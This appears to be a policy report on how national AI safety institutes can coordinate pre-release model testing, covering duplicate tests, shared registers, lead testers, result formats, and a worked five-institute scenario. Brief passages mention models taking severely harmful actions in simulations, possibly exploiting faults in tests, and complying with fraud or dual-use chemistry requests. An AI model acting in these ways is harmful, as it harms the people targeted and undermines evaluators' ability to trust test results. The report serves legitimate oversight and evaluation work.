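The British and American institutes, then called UK AISI and US AISI, tested two closed models together before release in 2024. Each ran independent tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, covering biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Their tests of OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December, covered the same areas except safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They also worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings.

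NIST described the Sonnet tests as "separate but complementary". Such tests cover more ground in a short time, which was useful because both institutes had only limited access before release. But their results are harder to use as a check on each other. If a model solves 30 percent of one institute's hacking tasks and 40 percent of the other's, the gap may only mean that the second set of tasks was easier. For biology, MLex mentions only American results, so there may have been no second set of results to compare.

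According to Anthropic, the two institutes later each tested its safety filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release.

When testers look for weaknesses, the overlap between their lists is more useful than an average. Suppose the British team finds 12 weaknesses and the American team finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The Americans found half of the weaknesses that the British found. If they also found about half of all the weaknesses, there are roughly 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 in total. The teams have found 16 between them, so about 4 remain.

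This estimate is too optimistic if both teams use similar methods. If both had found 9 of the same weaknesses, the calculation would give a total of about 13, and the teams would already have found them all. But they might have found the same ones because they looked in the same places. Institutes that want to estimate what they missed should therefore let their teams work separately and compare lists only at the end.

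In September 2026, Mythos 5.1 was a clear case for a second test because the model had improved greatly on a test run by Anthropic, the company that made it. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulation runs, down from roughly 80 percent with Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the test doesn't predict real-world behaviour. UK AISI could not check the 30 percent figure before release because it had no access to the model.

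### What a second test costs

Computing is often the cheapest part of repeating a test. The standard hacking runs in the third exercise covered 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which comes to at most about 3 billion tokens per model. At the prices UK AISI paid for two newer open-weight models in 2026, that would cost between $35 and $1,400. Repeating the Zero Energy test on GPT-6.2 Astra with 12 typical runs would cost about $2,000.

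Staff time costs far more. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. The report on the agent exercise names 70 contributors, whose work included translating about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 simulated tools. The two agents' work in nine languages produced about 2,800 records to grade. At an assumed ten minutes each, one person would need almost 12 working weeks to grade them all once. Smaller teams may need outside help. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists expertise from five research organisations for the multilingual exercise.

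The company also has to set up access, answer questions and fix faults. If this took two engineers five days each at $2,000 a day (again assumed figures), it would cost $20,000, ten times as much as the computing for a second Zero Energy test. The next test may cost less if the company can reuse what it has already given one institute, such as instructions and a working connection.

A second test need not delay the release if both institutes test at the same time. If they take turns and access lasts 20 business days, a first test of 15 days leaves 5 for the second. The White House's request in September 2026 that American officials test new models first would have cut UK AISI's testing time in this way, even if UK AISI had eventually received every model.

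In the example with a 10-point error, a duplicate test with r = 0.9 reduces the error by about 0.25 points, and a replication with r = 0.2 reduces it by about 2.25. The replication would therefore be equally good value at almost nine times the cost of the duplicate, but building an entirely new simulated network may cost more than that.

Some ways to make the errors differ take fewer resources. An institute can have new people grade the stored transcripts, which doesn't require access to the model or use up testing time before release. It can also use a test that another institute has built, as UK AISI did with the French benchmark.

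### The danger of everyone using the same method

Thurnherr argues for sharing partly because it saves effort. Institutes that can read each other's early research and methods can avoid needless duplication and make useful contributions sooner. But she warns that avoiding all duplication could create a "monoculture", in which all institutes rely on the same research and methods. She argues that in a new field, several institutes should examine some of the same results. She also notes that a strategy may be harder to correct once institutes have shared it.

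The formula supports her warning. If ten institutes' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average of their results is typically off by about 9.5 points. With two institutes and a correlation of 0.2, it is typically off by only 7.7. The ten would also tend to agree closely, which could give governments false confidence.

Shared errors may also affect some countries more than others. In the agent exercise, automated grading was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the grading tools, though they don't claim that this lack of control caused the errors.

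The argument for saving effort is still strong for models that few institutes can test. If only one institute has access and nobody has checked whether the model can help with biological weapons, repeating a hacking test for the sake of variety makes little sense. Common methods also make models easier to compare, which is one aim of the Network's 2026 guidance.

Institutes can keep most of these benefits if they record their work in the same way but keep some freedom over tasks, prompts and grading. In the pilot, the three teams found the gap in the maths scores because their choices differed, and they could explain it because they had documented those choices and shared their logs. A team should occasionally use different software too, since the error in the pilot came from the code that read the answers.

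### When to repeat a test

According to UK AISI's summary, France's institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first work out which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. It then advises them to start with light tests and go deeper only if they find something.

By the same reasoning, a second test is worth running if a plausible error in the first result would change an important decision and if the second test changes whatever would most likely have caused that error. Otherwise, the time is better used on a risk that nobody has tested.

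Suppose a government will warn its hospitals if a model's true success rate at a certain attack is above 20 percent, and the test has a typical error of 10 points. If the score is 60 percent, the true rate is almost certainly above 20, so a second test is unnecessary. If the score is 25 percent, there is about a 31 percent chance that the true rate is below 20 (assuming normally distributed errors), so a second test could well change the decision.

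The right check depends on the first result. If the model carried out a dangerous attack, someone should read the transcript to make sure it didn't exploit a fault in the test. If the model failed, the most likely explanations besides inability are weak elicitation and broken tasks, so a different team should try with its own prompts and tools. If an AI model graded the answers in a language it handles poorly, native speakers should grade a sample.

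Repeating a test exactly is worthwhile when luck is the main source of error, as it can be after only ten attempts at The Last Ones. It can also help if an institute doubts that the first tester reported the score correctly.

When a company supplies a new version of a model, testing it is a new test, even if the model's name and the tasks are the same. If only three days remain before release, a second team should usually spend them trying to disprove the first team's most reassuring finding.

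## Ways to divide the testing between institutes

A second team needs to know what the first team did before it can try to disprove that team's most reassuring finding. Institutes therefore need a way to tell each other what they are testing, and they can save more time by agreeing beforehand who tests what.

### A confidential register of tests

Before starting a test, an institute could enter the model version, the risk, the kind of test and the dates in a shared register. Afterwards it would add whether it had finished the test and whom to ask about the results, but it would keep the results themselves. Another institute planning a hacking test could then see that one was already registered, and either choose a different test or deliberately repeat that one.

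Adan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the Network might one day have a body acting as an information clearing house. The Network has not announced a register since then. The closest existing practice is preregistration, which the Network's 2026 guidance counts as best practice. Testers write and approve a plan of their experiments and a draft report before they connect to the model, and that plan contains most of what a register entry would need.

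A register would also show the tests that found nothing. Suppose institutes run 20 tests for abilities that a model doesn't have, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 64 percent (1 − 0.95^20). If each institute shares only its alarming results, the others may hear about one false alarm but not about the 19 tests that found nothing.

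Even an entry without results can be sensitive, because "biology test, weeks 40 to 42" next to a company's name reveals that a new model is coming. The register could hide the company's name from institutes without access, but then they couldn't tell which model the entry was about. An institute might also book a test and lose access after everyone else has skipped it, so bookings should lapse unless the institute confirms them every few days.

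### One lead tester for each model

A lead tester deals with the company on behalf of the other institutes. It sets up the connection to the model, confirms the model's version and safeguards, runs the basic tests, and passes on what the company allows. The company then has to answer most technical questions only once.

The Network's joint exercises worked partly like this, with Singapore running agents on tasks that other members had written or translated. Governments have divided up the assessment of chemicals on a larger scale. According to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*, they agreed that the tens of thousands of chemicals already on the market were too many for one country to investigate. Together they produced initial assessments of about 1,200, starting with those made or imported in the largest quantities.

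An institute that leads the testing of one model version can be denied access to the next, as UK AISI was with Mythos 5.1. The American institute is less likely to be denied access, but it has a conflict of interest when it reports on American companies to foreign governments. In its *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST said the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. Appointing a deputy tester from another country for each model version would help with both problems, but only if the company gives the deputy access too.

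### Specialising by risk or language

Institutes can also divide the testing by subject, so that one builds hacking tests, another builds biology tests, and others cover languages that few testers elsewhere speak. This saves the most work when tests take a long time to build. If five institutes each spent five months building a simulated network like Zero Energy, they would use 25 months of team time.

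In its joint exercises, the Network has mostly tried dividing the testing by language. It has also divided up its writing. It listed five open questions in February 2026, and Singapore's institute took the one about testing whole AI systems, Canada's took the one about sharing, and France's took the one about priorities.

Specialists without access to a model need someone else to run their tests. If only one institute understands the biology tests, the others will have trouble noticing when those tests are bad. Some dangers also combine several risks. For example, a model with a moderate biology score might be good enough at hacking to steal the laboratory instructions it lacks, and neither specialist's report would show this.

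### Shared software

Inspect, from UK AISI, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, are programs that send test questions to a model, handle errors and save logs. Both include many public benchmarks. Institutes that use the same program don't have to write this code themselves, and they can read each other's logs more easily.

Using different software can change a score by even more than it did in the Network's pilot exercise. An older model, LLaMA 65B, scored 63.7 on MMLU with one program and 48.8 with another (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026, *Every Eval Ever*).

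Using the same software isn't always enough either. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a testing framework from Stanford, and compared the individual answers with the published ones. On one benchmark, the two runs used different examples because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. On another, the published answers from the Pythia model were empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers and slightly better scores.

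A fault in a shared program also affects everyone who uses it, so it makes sense for a team to use different software occasionally. The logs should still be in a format the other institutes can read.

### A common format for results

*Every Eval Ever* is also the name of a proposed common format and of a public database that uses it. Each record covers one test run and has four required or recommended blocks of information, plus an optional file:

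- who ran the test, and whether they work for the model's developer
- which model they tested, and how they reached it
- the settings, such as temperature
- the scores, with their uncertainty and whether higher or lower is better
- optionally, the individual prompts and answers

Software automatically converts results from Inspect and two other common frameworks. By May 2026 the database contained more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks.

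The field for a score's meaning prevents some mistakes. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 on one standard text if the calculation divides by the number of tokens, and 8.79 if it divides by the number of words. Someone who saw both scores labelled only "perplexity" could think the model had got much worse.

But most testers leave out information that others need. Batzner and colleagues found that, averaged equally across the 31 formats in the database, only 27 percent of entries named the platform that ran the model and 23 percent gave the temperature. The format accepts incomplete records because requiring complete ones would exclude most existing results. It works best for text-based tests of a single model and only partly covers tests with images or several agents.

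Institutes could use a private version among themselves. In it, the tester should mark each empty field as withheld, never recorded or not needed. A reader could then ask for a missing temperature setting without wondering whether it was secret.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) builds on the Every Eval Ever format and presents the results to readers with different needs. In May, NIST assigned a task group in its AI consortium to write standard templates for documenting AI tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). If each project attracts its own users, institutes may still have to convert results between standard formats.

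### What the Network has agreed on

The members' February 2026 statement, published by UK AISI, lists eight areas of consensus. Evaluators should set a clear objective, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and match the test conditions to the purpose. They should check the quality of their results even on a small budget, report each evaluation separately, and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists. They should also give evidence that their results are valid, such as uncertainty estimates, and consider different languages and cultures.

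The members agreed that report templates are useful, but not on how flexible they should be. They also left open whether evaluators should use "risk models", which are theories of how a measured ability could lead to harm. In July, UK AISI listed the members' papers on the open questions, but none addressed either of these two. A template would probably help receiving institutes more than anything else on the list.

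*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is more specific. It covers ready-made tests that software or another AI model grades. It draws heavily on NIST's guidance and on UK AISI's advice on elicitation, so institutes that follow it will share some American and British assumptions.

The guidance says that testers who compare models should always use the same scoring criteria and graders. They may change the prompts if they want each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. Suppose UK AISI gets 40 percent from one model and Japan's institute gets 30 percent from another, each using the prompts it found worked best. The gap could come from the models or from how well each institute tuned its prompts. If both institutes also reported a run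 with the same fixed prompt, readers could see how much the tuning contributed.

| Part of the test | What the guidance asks for | Can institutes compare the results? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring criteria and graders | The same for all models | Yes |
| Prompts and settings | Fixed or tuned, depending on the objective | Only if both chose the same approach and, when tuning, made a similar effort |
| Benchmark | Whichever suits the objective | Not if they chose different ones |
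| Model version, provider and code version | A record of each | The record shows whether they can |
| Agents, safeguards, behavioural tendencies | Outside its scope | Not on the basis of this guidance |

The guidance also tells testers not to tune their prompts on the questions they use for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 2 to 5 questions for exploration, 70 to 80 percent of the questions for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. A benchmark with 100 questions would leave about 25 for the final score. If the model got half of them right, the 95 percent confidence interval would be roughly 32 to 68 percent. If a second institute supplied its own unseen questions on the same subject, the first could tune on its whole benchmark and use the new questions for the final score.

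The results that caused the most concern in 2026 came from The Last Ones, Zero Energy and the simulated supply-chain attacks. These all tested agents, which the guidance doesn't fully cover. The Network says many of its practices apply to agents too, but leaves the additional problems agents raise to other documents. The guidance also leaves out how to interpret results and studies of whether people do better at a task with a model's help. UK AISI said in July that the members would pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance.

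### "Test once, share with many"

A company can also have a private firm test its model and send the results to several institutes. In February 2025, Scale AI, an American company that builds tests and testing systems, announced an agreement to develop new evaluations with the American institute. Developers of any size could then have Scale test their models once and share the results with a global network of institutes "if desired". Scale hoped to set up similar programmes with other members of the Network.

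This would spare governments the cost of their own testing facilities, and a small developer could get a test without waiting for an institute to have time. But a company that sees its score before deciding whether to share it can hide a bad one. If ten companies take the test and the three with the worst scores keep them private, the institutes will see only the seven best scores. Companies should have to decide before the test whether to share the result.

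The first benchmark from the agreement, DualChem, came out in October 2026, about 20 months after the announcement. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 chemistry questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making compounds. The questions are realistic requests that could serve good or bad purposes. The government chose the subject, experts selected the questions, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them.

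Scale tested about 30 leading models. They were generally right about half the time, and the best was right roughly 67 percent of the time. Models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

A receiving institute could use these scores to decide which models to examine more closely on chemistry. The scores don't show how much a model would help a beginner in practice, which would require a study with people. Scale keeps the test data private, so an institute that wanted to test a local model on DualChem would need Scale or the American institute to run the test or share the questions.

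FedScoop mentions no company that used the agreement to send results to several institutes, and Scale wouldn't give details of its other work with CAISI. The agreement has produced a shared test, but there is no public sign yet of the sharing network Scale described. Scale's policy head, Max Fenkell, offered to build similar tests, which would also bring Scale business, in any other field the government wants.

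### How countries accept each other's chemical data

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has run a system of this kind since 1981. Under its Mutual Acceptance of Data, a country has to accept a chemical safety study from another participating country if the study meets three conditions, which OECD lists as follows:

1. The laboratory followed OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice.
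2. A national monitoring programme has inspected the laboratory.
3. OECD has successfully evaluated that national programme.

Inspectors from other countries visit each national programme every ten years. Companies can tell the OECD if a country rejects a study that it should have accepted.

Countries must accept the data, but they can draw their own conclusions from it. One government can ban a chemical that another allows on the basis of the same study. AI institutes could adopt this distinction, because two governments may agree that a model succeeded in 3 of 10 attacks and still disagree about whether that is too dangerous.

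Countries outside the OECD can join in two stages. According to the OECD, a provisional participant has to accept the other participants' data while it builds up its own inspection programme. After three experts have visited and the programme has passed its evaluation, the other participants have to accept that country's data too. Seven such countries, including India, Brazil and Singapore, have reached the second stage.

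The OECD estimated in 2019 that its chemical safety work saved about €318 million a year and cost a little over €8 million. Pesticides accounted for €207 million of the savings, about the cost of testing ten new pesticides from scratch at €21.5 million each. The estimate assumes that without this work, countries would reject 30 percent of each other's data on industrial chemicals and 35 percent of the data on new pesticides and biocides, such as disinfectants. These percentages come from industry surveys, so the true savings could be quite different, but the savings would have to be about 38 times smaller to fall below the costs.

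AI institutes shouldn't expect savings on this scale, since repeating a test of a model is much cheaper than testing a new pesticide.

### How countries accept each other's security certificates

The Common Criteria arrangement for security products has separate roles for countries that issue certificates and countries that only accept them. Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* calls them "authorizing" and "consuming" participants. The United States and Sweden are authorizing participants, while Austria is a consuming one. Cyprus joined as a consuming participant in August 2025, bringing the arrangement to 36 participants, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. About half of them issue certificates, judging by the list in *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI.

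Countries can accept some certificates only in part. Common Criteria has seven assurance levels, which indicate how thoroughly evaluators examined a product. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, countries recognize each other's certificates only up to level 2, or up to level 4 if the product meets requirements developed by an international technical community. A product certified at a higher level without those requirements counts abroad as level 2.

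AI institutes could set a similar limit by accepting each other's scores on simple question-and-answer tests now, while asking for more evidence before accepting hacking or biology results. This would be a cautious start, but it would help least with hacking and biology, the dangers receiving institutes most want to know about.

### What AI testing still lacks

Both systems rely on agreed methods. The Network's guidance is a start, but it doesn't fully cover agents. It is also only advice to evaluators, so it doesn't oblige any institute to accept another's result, whereas the OECD's 1981 decision is binding.

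The chemical system also relies on inspecting the testers. There is no public record of AI institutes inspecting each other, although they could start without a treaty. Three visitors from other institutes could watch a team test an open-weight model on a simulated network that contains a few deliberate faults. If the team missed the faults, the other institutes would have a reason to be careful with its results. Testing methods change quickly, so the visits would probably need to be repeated every year or two.

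The hardest condition to meet is that the product stays the same. A chemical keeps the same structure, so an old study of it can still be useful. UK AISI's April results on Mythos Preview, however, were out of date by May. Institutes can't stop companies from updating their models, but they can limit any recognition of each other's results to one model version and a short period.

Industry support also helped the chemical system, which reduces repeated testing and makes products easier to sell abroad. As with medicines, an AI company gains much less from such a system if it can already sell its model without the test.

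### Five institutes, two with access, three weeks to release

Suppose UK AISI and the American institute get access to a new model 15 business days before release, while the Canadian, Japanese and Kenyan institutes get none. The company supplies the planned public version and a version without safeguards. It agrees that the other three institutes may receive all scores on release day and urgent warnings at any time. Before release, it also lets the Kenyan institute see the model's answers to that institute's own prompts.

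Setting up takes two days, and writing the reports takes another two. One team needs eight days to test hacking and eight more to test biology and chemistry. A single institute would need 16 days for testing but have only 11. If the two institutes each take one test, they finish both by day 10 and have three days left for a repeat.

| Institute | Its work | What it receives before release |
|---|---|---|
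| UK AISI, as lead | Sets up access, tests hacking, runs Kenya's prompts | American scores and settings |
| American institute, as deputy | Tests biology and chemistry, then repeats one test | British scores and settings |
| Canadian institute | Runs the hacking tasks on open-weight models for comparison | The hacking tasks, over a secure channel |
| Japanese institute | Supplies a simulated water plant that it has built and kept secret | Reports of any faults in the plant |
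| Kenyan institute | Writes 100 Swahili fraud prompts and grades the answers | The public version's answers to those prompts |

On day 10 the institutes compare their findings. Two experts read the transcripts and confirmed that the version without safeguards gave substantial help with a dangerous biology task. Kenya's graders found that the public version complied with 35 of the 100 fraud requests, so UK AISI has already told the company. In the hacking test, the model failed all ten attempts to take over an industrial control system.

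The institutes should repeat the hacking test, which the model failed in all 10 attempts. The company might cite this result as a reason to release the model with weak cyber safeguards, but poor prompts or a fault in the simulation could have caused the failures. Even if the test was sound, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the model's success rate goes up to about 28 percent. The other two findings matter just as much, but people have already checked them by reading what the model wrote.

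The American team therefore spends days 11 to 13 using its own prompts and tools to test whether the model can attack Japan's simulated water plant. Suppose the model succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts, and the transcripts show that it didn't exploit a fault in the simulation. The institutes can no longer report that the model can't carry out such an attack. They tell the company and their own governments the same day, and send Canada, Japan and Kenya a warning that describes the weakness and how to fix it, without naming the model. On release day, all three countries receive the scores, the settings, Canada's comparison and a list of what the testers withheld.

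One risk to the plan is that the US government asks the company to keep the model from UK AISI, as it did in September 2026. The American institute would then have to take over as lead, drop the repeat and shorten both main tests. UK AISI could still send the hacking tasks to the American institute.

If the company supplies a new version on day 12, both teams should stop and rerun a small part of each test on it. They should also mark the earlier results in the register as coming from the old version, so that nobody mistakes them for results on the model that customers can buy.
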